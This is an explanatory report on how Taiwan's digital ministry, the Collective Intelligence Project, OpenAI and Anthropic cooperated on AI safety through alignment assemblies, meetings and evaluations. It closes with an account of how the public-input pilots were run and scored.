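# How governments take part in AI safety work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers

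## What a government joins when it joins AI safety work

Most governments deal with AI companies as regulators or customers. Since 2023 some have also worked with them on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended behaviour. These governments work mostly with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

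Taiwan is an early example. On 25 May 2023, its Ministry of Digital Affairs announced in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023) that it had become an "official partner" of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that was about to run public discussions on how AI should behave. The ministry named OpenAI, Anthropic and two research groups, The GovLab and GETTING-Plurality, as other CIP partners.

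### What the ministry agreed to

The ministry had a partnership with CIP, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own with CIP. There was no deal between the government and OpenAI, and moda announced no direct arrangement with either company. Under the published terms, neither company owed Taiwan access to a model, money or a reply.

For its part, the ministry planned to start "Ideathons", contests for ideas about living with AI, in July and to hold workshops in August on how Taiwan should respond to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Taiwan's cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time, so the results had an obvious use at home. The ministry wrote in *Alignment Assemblies*, its policy page on the partnership, that it anticipated giving "critical information" to technology developers as well as policymakers, but this did not oblige the recipients to do anything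 with it.

Officials mostly described the ministry as CIP's partner. The ministry's Chinese-language report on a trip in early 2024 says it formally became CIP's partner in May 2023, and *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI* repeats this in April 2024. Another ministry release from 2024, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, is a little less precise, saying that the ministry joined the programme with CIP "and other world-class partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI". Audrey Tang, the minister until May 2024, has been looser still, saying that the ministry "collaborates with" OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2024, with the companies listening, Tang returned to the exact terms, describing a project "jointly launched" with CIP in which the ministry was an official partner.

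"Collaborates" is loosely accurate, since Tang and people at OpenAI had been talking since well before the programme. As a minister without portfolio, Tang had visited OpenAI and met the team that later became Anthropic, which Tang attributed to being "just an open-source community leader". Then, apparently in the spring of 2023, Tang had a long video call with Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to know how Taiwan consults its public online. The ministry published the transcript as *Conversation with OpenAI*.

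Tang says that call "did eventually lead to" OpenAI's blog post *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI published it on 25 May 2023, the same day as moda's announcement, and described CIP in it as a group "with whom we are partnering on public input to AI". The claim that the call led to the post rests on Tang's word, though the timing fits. Any influence came through conversation and needed no agreement between the two sides.

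### The organisation in the middle

Two of the four main parties are companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes a rival family of models called Claude.

The ministry is more unusual. Thian, in *'Turning conflicts into co-creation'*, quoted Tang calling it "one of the very few ministries" to put democratic participation, digital policy and cybersecurity in one agency. That combination partly explains why a government body with a stake in AI safety would bring a plan for public workshops.

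CIP was new and very small. According to moda, two people launched it in August 2022: Divya Siddarth, a social scientist who had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind. They began the programme that Taiwan joined in February 2023. CIP has charitable status in the United States and says in *Funding partnerships* that it relies on donations and currently takes no money from commercial partnerships or contracts.

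That makes CIP fairly independent, with qualifications. *Democracy and AI* (2025), its review of that year, lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, among CIP's funders and still lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. An organisation like this needs the companies' goodwill because it has nobody else to take the public's views to.

CIP and the ministry also overlapped. When CIP launched the programme with *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, it listed Audrey Tang as one of five people on the team, so the minister whose ministry joined the programme was also helping to run it. Nobody hid this, and moda wrote that it had initiated the project with CIP during the Summit for Democracy, a US-led meeting of governments in March 2023. It is therefore slightly too simple to say that a government joined an outside body's programme. The overlap has lasted. Tang represented CIP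 at an event in London in 2025, and was Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large by the time of an interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026).

Tang had explained to Zaremba why a third party should be involved. Opponents of a public consultation can always attack the host. In Taiwan around 2014, one big party would have dismissed anything run by the other as a show, so the organisers of vTaiwan, an online consultation process, looked for hosts that both sides trusted, such as the national academy. Tang advised OpenAI to do the same and let somebody like Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, run the discussion. That host could then invite DeepMind and Anthropic to take part in the same format. CIP ended up in roughly that role, with a government also involved.

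### What an alignment assembly is

CIP called its events alignment assemblies. In AI research, alignment means making an AI system behave as intended. This is hard because a system can do exactly what someone asked for and still produce a result they hate. The New York Times columnist Peter Coy used the story of King Midas to illustrate this when he reported on Tang's plans in *Can A.I. and Democracy Fix Each Other?* (2023). Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then turned his daughter to gold when he embraced her.

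The definition leaves open whose intentions count. An engineer at a frontier developer could reasonably answer "ours", and for a long time that was more or less the practice. CIP wanted the public's to count, and wrote of bringing technology "into alignment with collective values". This is as much a political claim as a technical one. A model could follow its developer's wishes perfectly and still not meet CIP's standard.

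An assembly brings members of the public together, online or in person, to deliberate or vote on how AI should behave or how society should govern it. Tang has described three steps. A sample of citizens sets an agenda online, the organisers discuss that agenda with the stakeholders, and somebody turns the outcome into "something that aligns or steers AI systems". The last step is the difficult one because only the people who build the system can carry it out.

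For that reason CIP tried to tie each assembly to a particular decision and to whoever would make it. A committed audience is a decision-maker that promises to consider and answer the results, without promising to adopt them. Tang had explained to Zaremba how this works. Before the discussion opens, the host promises to answer, say, the ten statements that win the broadest agreement across opposing groups, whatever they turn out to be. As a minister, Tang used to pledge in advance to spend four or seven hours answering people point by point, sometimes on a remote island. If the host fails to answer, participants conclude that it was "running a survey for show", and the result loses credibility.

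### The 2023 programme

CIP's roadmap for the year, which it published under the title *Alignment Assemblies*, had five pilots.

| Partner | Question | Intended use of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None named; participants came from the Summit for Democracy | What do policymakers around the world expect generative AI to do to democracy? | A first survey of opinion |
| OpenAI | Which risks and harms of language models does the US public want measured and reduced? | Model evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation |
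| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should the Ideathon, and government policy in general, respond to generative AI? | The shape of the Ideathon, then policy over the following year |
| Anthropic | Which principles does the public want AI to follow? | A constitution for training a model |
| Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences | How should it respond when developers train AI on works under its licences? | The organisation's own response |

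An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might ask a model several hundred questions about an election and count the false answers. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article for OpenAI's own forum (Andresen, 2023), quotes Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, calling evaluations "actionable and important for AI companies". But Siddarth admitted in the same discussion that you can't simply ask the public which evaluations they would design. The pilot instead asked people which risks worried them and left the test design to experts.

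A constitution here is a written list of principles used to train a language model's behaviour. Anthropic had written its own. For the pilot, CIP and Anthropic trained a model on a constitution that members of the public had helped to write, as CIP explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a pilot about their own models, with about a thousand American participants. Taiwan's pilot was about Taiwan's policy, so it was Taiwan's government that had committed to listening to what its citizens said. The roadmap included no way to pass their views on to OpenAI or Anthropic.

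Tang clearly meant the views to reach the labs anyway. "We share with OpenAI and Anthropic and other AI labs", Tang said, "for them to align the AI to the communal norms." Tang also said that after the opening pilot, the organisers had passed the findings to leading labs and encouraged them to join more detailed discussions. These channels were informal and depended on Tang's contacts and the companies' curiosity. A ministry under a less well-connected minister would have had a much weaker partnership.

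In *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), its review after nine months, CIP wrote that most participatory processes, including its own, were advisory, relied on the voluntary commitment of the organisations involved and "create little accountability". It added that work remained "to bind this input to outcomes". These damaging admissions deserve more weight than the warm quotations from partners in the same review, because CIP had the most reason to promote the programme.

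### What the company promises

Joining a programme of public discussions is only one way for a government to take part in safety work. The ways differ in what the company promises and in who can act if it breaks that promise.

The weakest promise is to listen to the public, which in practice means considering the results of an assembly and responding to them. Nobody can enforce this promise, so a company that ignores the results risks only looking bad.

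A company can also promise to let the state test its models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. The memoranda gave the institute access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. Courts do not normally enforce a memorandum of understanding, so if a company withdrew, the government would have to rely on publicity, its influence as a customer, or new legislation. It helps if outsiders can read the terms. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* recounts that in 2026 the White House brought in leading AI companies to discuss a voluntary review of frontier models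 before release, and chose not to publish the framework.

A company may also promise to follow stated safety practices, either in a document it signs with governments or in one it publishes on its own. This is the typical voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty if broken. Twelve companies published their own frontier safety frameworks in 2025, with uneven implementation, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025).

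A government can enforce such practices only once a legislature has written them into law, which some legislatures have begun to do. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists the elements that California, New York and Illinois have converged on, including a documented safety framework, public disclosure of risk assessments and the reporting of serious incidents.

A ministry can ask the same company for more than one of these promises. In April 2024, eleven months after it joined CIP's programme, moda met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and raised the idea that they submit their language models to its own testing centre.

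## Why a ministry and a developer would work together

The groundwork for that request went back at least to 10 October 2023, when Tang met James Hairston, who had led OpenAI's international policy work for about five months. Hairston wanted to know how his team could help the ministry, and Tang had many suggestions. The transcript, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*, is an unusually frank record of what a government wants from a frontier developer.

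Both sides could edit the transcript before publication. Tang told Hairston at the start that he could remove anything sensitive, including his own questions. The transcript may therefore leave things out, but Tang would have had good reason to keep in any firm promises from OpenAI, and it contains hardly any.

### What Tang asked for

Tang's most specific complaint was about language. Taiwan has about 20 national languages, among them Mandarin, Hakka, 16 indigenous languages and Taigi, which most elderly people speak more naturally than Mandarin. Tang said that when users tried Taigi on OpenAI's models, they got Cantonese labelled as Taiwanese. This also hindered the ministry's own plans. In the call with Zaremba earlier that year, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed, Tang said GPT-4 could handle only one of the 20 languages, so using it to run public consultations would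 worsen the existing bias towards Mandarin.

Taiwan could offer data and people in return. Its researchers had already helped Meta with a model that translates speech between Taigi and English. Volunteers were also donating recordings to Common Voice, a speech collection run by the Mozilla Foundation. Taiwanese civic hackers had set up a chat channel where people typed weird sentences so that the collection would include local idiom. But Taiwan had no way to get this work into OpenAI's models.

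OpenAI had worked with Iceland on Icelandic, which looked like a precedent. Tang pointed out that "pretty much nothing publicly-visible followed after that" and asked what was going on. Hairston replied in October that the work continued. OpenAI was still figuring out which data to use and at what stage of training, he said, and wanted to come to partners with "the right technical asks". He called better language performance a major priority, said it might take a while, and offered to introduce the ministry to OpenAI's researchers. Months earlier, when Tang first raised Iceland, Zaremba's colleague Arka Dhar had offered more, saying "we can absolutely help you get that out".

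Tang also wanted shared evaluations. The ministry planned to open its AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) by the end of the year, and legislators and constituents kept asking whether any benchmark could show how well a model understood Taiwan. They also asked, for example, whether better prompting could still improve that understanding or had reached its limit. AIEC would write such tests and use alignment assemblies to collect more from the public. OpenAI already kept a public collection of evaluations, so the two efforts could plausibly be combined.

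Tang argued that this needed no research breakthrough. Just as a manufacturer can report how many parts per million of carbon its product emits, a developer could publish how much "epistemic injustice" its model causes. (In this context, the philosophical term roughly means that some people's knowledge doesn't count because of who they are or what language they speak.) A company could admit a bad score and then get credit for improving it. Hairston said evaluation work was "really exciting to us" but did not commit OpenAI to any particular test. Three weeks earlier, Tang had also discussed cooperation on evaluations with Meta executives, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023).

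Tang's next two requests borrowed ideas from computer security. The first was for "open" red teaming, in which outsiders can join in attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The second was for a neutral hub for the results, through which frontier developers could share reports of vulnerabilities without giving away trade secrets. The hub would resemble CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own number so that engineers know they are discussing the same one. NIST might run the hub, or Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, or a few such bodies together.

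Tang chaired the Taiwanese institute, so the request was partly an offer of its services. Tang called it the most critical request, and it had already been discussed at length with NIST's director. Hairston favoured bringing more governments and civil society groups into testing. He answered the proposal for a hub with "Yes, looking forward to that" and listed red teaming among the topics to keep discussing. He didn't say whether OpenAI would report anything to anyone.

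The British government was about to host an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Tang thought its focus on extinction and on misuse that kills millions was too narrow. Tang's remaining request was for the summit to consider measuring AI's chronic harms as well, in the same spirit as some counts by which climate change kills more people than the coronavirus did, but over more years.

But Tang admitted that measuring them is hard. Anyone can put up an air-quality sensor without a permit, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private and people don't want them monitored. Tang suggested "data altruism organisations", trusted intermediaries to which people would donate their experiences with AI, using cryptography to share the findings without revealing the conversations. In response to the request, Hairston said only that he would be curious to see what came out of the summit, then asked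 which other projects Tang found exciting.

Finally, Tang asked why OpenAI had not released small open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Tang wanted this because a community with the weights can correct a bias itself instead of waiting for the developer. Tang had heard of plans for such a release and wondered whether fear of proliferation had stopped it. Hairston said "that's what I'll have to get back to" and mentioned OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November.

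The ministry had already heard a fuller answer early in 2023, when Jie Tang, an OpenAI employee visiting Taiwan, told the minister that some early users of GPT-3 had used it in ways that involved child sexual abuse material, and that OpenAI wanted to remain able to block such people. The company was also wary of decisions it could not reverse. Jie Tang could imagine OpenAI gradually opening its older models while keeping control of the newest, but gave this as a personal view in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Niffer Nan and Jie Tang*. OpenAI released open-weight language models in August 2025, nearly two years after Hairston promised to follow up.

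Hairston was a policy executive who didn't decide what went into training, and he said so more or less openly, so it would be unfair to call all this stonewalling. Still, he deferred both questions that asked what OpenAI had actually done, on Iceland and on open weights, and the requests he welcomed were ones he could welcome without committing OpenAI to anything.

### Cybersecurity or arms control

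Several of these requests follow from an argument Tang had been making for some time. People often compare dangerous AI to nuclear weapons. That comparison implies a threshold, like a level of uranium enrichment, below which everyone can take part and above which almost no one can. Policy then consists of restricting the most powerful models and chips to a few actors.

Tang preferred to treat AI safety like cybersecurity, where engineers "assume breach". They take for granted that a system has security holes, pay outsiders to look for them, hold drills, and have whoever finds a hole tell the vendor before making it public. Response teams handle problems that arise after release. Tang also cited Anthropic's idea of a sixfold safety margin as an example of planning for surprises.

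The reasons are clearest in a September 2023 conversation between Tang and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs as *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*. Lessig asked whether governments could build controls into the chips. Tang thought that would gain them maybe two years. Tang said a laptop could already run models better than the free version of ChatGPT. Tang added that whoever trained the first superintelligent system could use it to produce extremely good training data, and others could then use that data to copy the system on outdated chips. Tang also compared restricting open models to restricting cryptography, because in both cases only the bad people would have the technology.

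Lessig objected that the spread of open models was part of the danger, since eventually nobody would be able to stop the development of more capable ones. Tang replied that Lessig was assuming constant investment in safety, when safety researchers also learn from each generation of open models and are better prepared for the next. But Tang conceded that this argument made sense only if the world spent about as much on safety as on capability, and put the actual ratio of safety to capability researchers at one to thirty.

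By Jie Tang's own figures, the condition that would make openness safe was far from being met, which is a large concession. The cybersecurity analogy is also weak because a software company can usually patch a hole, but a developer can't patch copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. This is what Tang meant about doors. The cybersecurity approach is much more convincing for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the proposals for red teaming and a reporting hub work well.

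Tang didn't treat the two approaches as mutually exclusive, and had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The cybersecurity view also suits a digital ministry. Under an arms-control regime, Taiwan would matter mainly because it makes the chips, but if AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity, a ministry with its own security institute can work on it directly.

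### The ministry's reasons

Taiwan had little legal hold over a company in San Francisco, and moda wasn't the government's main rule-maker on AI. In May 2023, after the city of Taoyuan announced plans to put ChatGPT on its telephone hotline, Taipei Times (2023) reported that the National Science and Technology Council was compiling guidelines on official use of AI. Tang had told Jie Tang that moda saw itself as a "coaching body" rather than a supervising one. A body in that role can't fine companies, so it depends on their willingness to talk to it.

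Taiwan did have a law against fake investment advertisements on social media, and by Tang's account it worked. If a platform leaves up such an advertisement after someone has reported it, and a user loses a million dollars, the platform owes the million. Tang told Lessig that Meta "suddenly became much more responsible" once the law was in force. But that law deals with an identifiable loss in Taiwan, and it's much harder to write one that makes OpenAI train its models in Taigi.

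The ministry also had a deadline, because Taiwan would elect a president and a legislature in January 2024. The election was the first in a long run of democratic elections that year, and Tang expected foreign attackers to use generative AI against it. The ministry had reason to worry. It was founded in August 2022, just after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, when missiles flew over the island and hackers disrupted official websites. Tang told Lessig that the founders had meant the ministry to put economic progress first, but the attacks made safety the top priority. No new law on AI could have been ready in time for the election, but a contact at OpenAI could reply to an email before then.

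A basic law on AI was still in draft, so the ministry also needed to find out what it could sensibly require. Tang explained this to Husan Chahal, a researcher on OpenAI's geopolitics team, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*. Taiwan was using public money to build its own language model, TAIDE, partly because risk reports mean little to officials who have never trained a model. The ministry wanted to test techniques for sending a model encrypted queries that its owner couldn't read. "If we haven't tested these things," Tang said, "we cannot in the future make demands to you."

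OpenAI, in turn, wanted the ministry's experience with online public consultation. Taiwan had used the method since at least 2015, when it worked out rules for Uber that way, and Tang told Zaremba that the vTaiwan process had led to half a dozen laws and regulations. Few governments knew from experience how such a process goes wrong.

Tang said that publishing the transcript of a talk with OpenAI was a very inexpensive way to show local stakeholders what the ministry was thinking, so that a later policy would "not catch the stakeholders unaware".

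### The developer's reasons

OpenAI wanted to learn about public deliberation. Zaremba asked where it fails, and Dhar asked how to recruit participants who represented humanity rather than OpenAI's existing customers. Someone who had done this work for years answered both in detail, free of charge. Taiwanese speech data and a locally written set of tests would be useful in the same way, because a company in California can't easily tell whether a model's Taigi is good.

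Chahal's project compared how officials in seven places understood AI risk: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands. OpenAI chose them for their current or potential role in the semiconductor supply chain. The company depends on chips, so it benefits from knowing what worries officials in these places. Chahal hoped the results would help international cooperation, and they may well do so. But Chahal also said OpenAI might never publish them and would share them internally and with the participants.

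Legitimacy is another reason for a developer to work with a ministry. Tang told Lessig that companies joining the assemblies saw them partly as a customer survey and partly as a way to have "an air of democratic legitimacy", but added that this "may be a bit of an abuse of that word". A minister's participation presumably helps companies appear legitimate.

The clearest example of early notice came on 19 March 2024, when Hairston called to preview a feature that OpenAI was launching that week. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published the transcript with nearly all of his substantive answers redacted, but it left in Tang's questions about whether the tool worked in real time and whether its policy would favour incumbents in an election. Tang then told OpenAI that the ministry would take an amendment to the digital signature law to parliament the next day. Together with a new anti-fraud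 act, the amendment would require every online advertisement to carry a valid digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who had posted it.

So each side got a little advance warning. The transcript shows everything Taiwan gave OpenAI but almost nothing OpenAI gave in return.

Hairston had also learned in October that cabinet guidelines barred officials from processing personal or confidential data with generative AI, unless the model ran locally without an internet connection. That rules out a good deal of government business for a company that sells access to models over the internet. Talking with the minister lets the company learn about such a rule before it loses a contract.

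### Does the ministry "collaborate with" OpenAI and Anthropic?

When Tang said that the ministry "collaborates with" OpenAI and Anthropic, the phrase lumped together two quite different relationships.

The ministry had plenty of direct dealings with OpenAI. Tang held published conversations with at least six OpenAI people between early 2023 and March 2024, and the company joined the four-company meeting that April. But the formal link ran through CIP. Tang told Chahal that the ministry was, "like OpenAI", a partner of CIP under a memorandum of understanding. Saying that the ministry "collaborates with" OpenAI is therefore generous, though not false.

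The case for Anthropic is weaker. Little is on record beyond Tang's old acquaintance with its founding team and the shared place in CIP's programme, and the ministry does not appear to have published a transcript of any meeting with Anthropic. The two are connected mostly through Tang personally. In archive.tw's *Conversation with Yasmin Green* (2023), from a transcript archive that Tang helps to run, Tang told Green, the head of Google's Jigsaw unit, that "we just published with Anthropic", meaning the experiment with a publicly written constitution. Tang also answered "Yours truly" when Green asked who had run the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments.

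Green then asked whether this was spare-time work or part of the ministry's work. Tang called it "my 20% project", begun that March with Siddarth and Huang, the founders of CIP. Tang had also told Chahal that one working day a week went to AI safety. "We" in these statements therefore seems to mean Tang and CIP, not ministry staff, although a minister's working day isn't really private time.

Tang was more careful in print. In *The people's AI will strengthen, not scupper, democracy*, published in The Strategist, Tang credited the Anthropic experiment to CIP's project and described the ministry as part of that project, along with the two companies. Tang later said that OpenAI and Anthropic "have run alignment assemblies with the CIP", which is the most reliable version. For Anthropic, the evidence supports saying that the company and the ministry belonged to the same programme and that the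 minister personally worked on one of its experiments.

### The capture objection

Such a friendly relationship invites suspicion of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to gain control of their own regulation and use it for their benefit. Stigler had material interests in mind, however, and the published terms involved no payment between OpenAI and moda. A better fit is *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) by the legal scholar James Kwak, which argues that regulators can adopt an industry's view without a bribe or job offer, because they identify with its people, admire them and move in the same social circles. Tang had worked on Siri for six years, knew people at the leading labs and shared their vocabulary.

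Scholars of public participation also criticize consultation that gives people no power. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks ways of involving the public by how much power they give people. It classes consultation as a form of tokenism because those consulted can't make anyone act on what they say. A committed audience, which promises an answer but not adoption, ranks at roughly the same level. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, applies this concern to AI and warns of "participation-washing", in which a company takes credit for involving people without giving them any real say.

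The timing makes this worse because a company looks more democratic as soon as a minister appears publicly with it. The public benefits only if the company later changes something, and by then few people are paying attention.

Lessig told Tang that Facebook had employed excellent engineers who pushed for safety, and that management overruled them every time. The same concern applies to moda's contacts, who were mostly researchers and policy staff. Lessig asked whether there was an alternative "less capturable by the companies". Tang suggested a nationalised supercomputing cluster as a fallback in case the labs "defect", and acknowledged that it would take a mobilisation on the scale of a pandemic response.

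Tang had similar doubts. Speaking "wearing my civil society hat", the minister told Chahal that work like OpenAI's survey of officials, "while noble, reinforces existing structural imbalances", because those who hold power reach a tacit understanding with each other. Chahal answered that the team was only trying to gauge and translate the different conversations, and Tang did not press the point.

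There is little sign that the contact made the ministry more lenient. In the same period, Taiwan kept its liability rule for platforms, restricted official use of cloud-based AI, and drafted the signature requirement for advertisements. The part of the objection about credibility is harder to answer, because a minister told audiences around the world that OpenAI was listening to the public, and OpenAI owed Taiwan nothing in return.

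The usual argument for cooperation is that a ministry with no access to the technology and no experts of its own can't regulate it well, and will ban the wrong things, copy the EU's rules, or believe what the company's lobbyists say. Tang's remark about being unable to make demands without testing is a version of this argument. Tang also told Lessig that public input makes it easier for companies to persuade their shareholders or boards to spend more on safety, so even "baby steps" deserved encouragement.

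The reply is right about expertise, but it supports these conversations less than it seems to, because moda learned very little about OpenAI's models from OpenAI. Anyone could discover the models' problems with Taigi by using them in that language. Officials learned how models work by helping to build TAIDE and by running open models on their own machines, and AIEC could test any product on the market without talking to the developer first. A ministry needs the company's cooperation, or a law, to see a model before release or look inside one, and nobody at OpenAI offered either kind of access in October 2023.

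Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a better safeguard in *Tripartism* (1991). They argued that a regulator can work closely with an industry provided that a public-interest group takes part in the same discussions, with the same information and the same power to sue the company. In AI Now Institute's 2026 interview, Tang calls for something similar, "plural governance" centred on organisations that are neither state nor market. By that standard, moda partly succeeded. It used CIP as an intermediary, but CIP had no power to sue. The ministry published its transcripts, which is more than most governments do, but let OpenAI black out the answers.

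## How OpenAI and Anthropic have used public input

CIP's two 2023 pilots with frontier developers can help test the complaint about participation-washing, because both were documented in detail and the companies have had three years to act on participants' answers.

### A thousand Americans and 136 statements

OpenAI's pilot was a survey about risk. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives the fullest account of it. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" by saying what they wanted to make sure of.

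They did this on a website called AllOurIdeas. Voters see two statements and pick the one they prefer, then see another two, and so on. They can also add their own statements, which later voters compare with the rest. The site ranks the statements by a score based on each one's wins and losses, which CIP called the priority score. A statement that wins two contests out of three scores roughly 67.

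The score is relative, so a low score doesn't show that the public rejects an idea. A statement that nearly everyone agrees with can still score low if people like the other statements even more.

CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool before voting started, and participants added the other 44. CIP tried to make each of its statements correspond to something a developer could evaluate, such as whether a language model pretends to be human. The top five statements all came from participants, which suggests that CIP's staff had not anticipated very well what people would say.

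The winning statement, with 67 points, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and that overreliance on something people don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66, followed by controls to detect hate speech and planned violence (64), a wish that AI should help people and not hurt them (64), and a demand for transparency from its developers (63). The gaps are so small that the order within the top five probably means little. The winning statement also contains two ideas. CIP read it mainly as a worry about overreliance, but people who only wanted clearer explanations would have voted for it too.

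CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. The top three categories, oversight, understanding and governance, all concern how society deals with risks in general. Misuse scored highest among the categories about a particular kind of risk. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" ranked last of the 136 statements, and CIP concluded from this that people "categorically reject" a Wild West.

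That's probably right, but the contest was a little lopsided. CIP's moderators removed statements that they thought nobody could act on, and their example was one saying that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. Participants could therefore vote for AI without rules but not for having no AI. (Strictly speaking, a company could act on that statement. It just wouldn't want to.)

CIP chose the topic because it wanted results that developers could turn into evaluations. But the public mostly raised issues such as whether developers have enough oversight, which can't be tested in a model the way hate speech can. Only one of CIP's six recommendations was for a new kind of evaluation.

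Six participants also met OpenAI at a roundtable. CIP didn't choose them at random, but contacted the first few people who had said they were interested, talked to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, and recruited six. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to GPS, which has stopped people from memorising their surroundings, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another feared that governments would hand decisions to AI because it was better at making them. A third had only just found out that chatbots don't generally learn from their conversations with users, and wished somebody had made this public.

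### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI took part as a committed audience and agreed to attend the roundtable. But CIP had told people when it recruited them that the process would inform decision-making at leading AI labs, so a participant could easily have believed that OpenAI had promised more than it had.

CIP printed OpenAI's response at the back of the report. It is two paragraphs long.

| CIP's recommendation to companies | OpenAI's response |
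|---|---|
| Monitor the effects of models after release | Said it was dedicated to understanding these effects, with no plan or date |
| Create evaluations for overreliance | Agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation, and pointed to its existing discussion of the risk for GPT-4 |
| Show that they enforce their usage policies | None |
| Share data on how people use the models | Spoke generally of sharing insights with the public, the industry and governments |
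| Invest in AI literacy and plain explanations | Pointed to recent blog posts |
| Create forums for public input | Pointed to its grants for democratic input and its network of outside testers |

OpenAI was already doing nearly everything specific in its response. It had announced the grants in May, before anyone had voted. The response also fell well short of the practice Tang had described to Zaremba, in which the host answers the most popular statements one by one. OpenAI discussed overreliance, which ranked first, but didn't say whether it agreed that AI needed more regulation, which ranked second by a single point.

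Still, OpenAI kept its promise, which was only to show up and respond. The promise was weak because CIP set no minimum standard for a response, and nobody had to report a year later on what had happened.

OpenAI later did some of what CIP had recommended. Since February 2024 it has published reports about accounts it shut down for hacking, fraud and propaganda. These reports are some evidence that it enforces its policies, but they describe selected cases, and CIP had suggested overall figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) breaks down what people use the product for, which is very close to the data CIP wanted companies to share.

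The record on overreliance is more mixed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial on loneliness and emotional dependence with nearly 1,000 people. In October 2025, OpenAI also added a rule that discourages its models from encouraging emotional reliance, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But the roundtable participants were worried about losing the ability to think for themselves, which is a different problem.

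A survey from June 2023 probably caused little of this. OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to study its users and publicise its work against hackers. It never said which recommendations it accepted, so outsiders can't reliably tell what it did because of the survey and what it would have done anyway.

### How Polis finds agreement

Anthropic's pilot got further because the public's answers were used to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the pilot step by step. CIP's two founders and five people at Anthropic wrote the paper, so the people who ran the experiment also evaluated it. They thank Tang and 13 others in the acknowledgements for support and guidance.

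The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region. However, the researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter had drawn junk responses. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. That seems optimistic, because many people who have heard of ChatGPT never talk about it, and AI will affect them too.

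Participants voted through Polis, the software that vTaiwan had used for its discussion of Uber. Polis shows one statement at a time, and the voter can agree, disagree or pass. In Anthropic's version, people had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The researchers started with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

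Polis then sorts the voters into groups. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, with one number for each statement. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which these rows differ most. Polis uses these as the axes of a map on which each voter is a point, and people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the points into groups. Polis forms the groups from votes alone, without using anyone's party or religion. It found two groups in Anthropic's data.

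The next step is to score each statement by how well it does in every group. The researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus, or GAC:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Here P(agree | group 1, s) is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group 1 agrees with statement s. The score ranges from 0, when any group has no members who agree, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees.

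For example, suppose there is a large group of 100 voters and a small group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Large group: agree | Small group: agree | All voters: agree | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Statement B | 68 of 100 (68%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 102 of 150 (68%) | 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46 |

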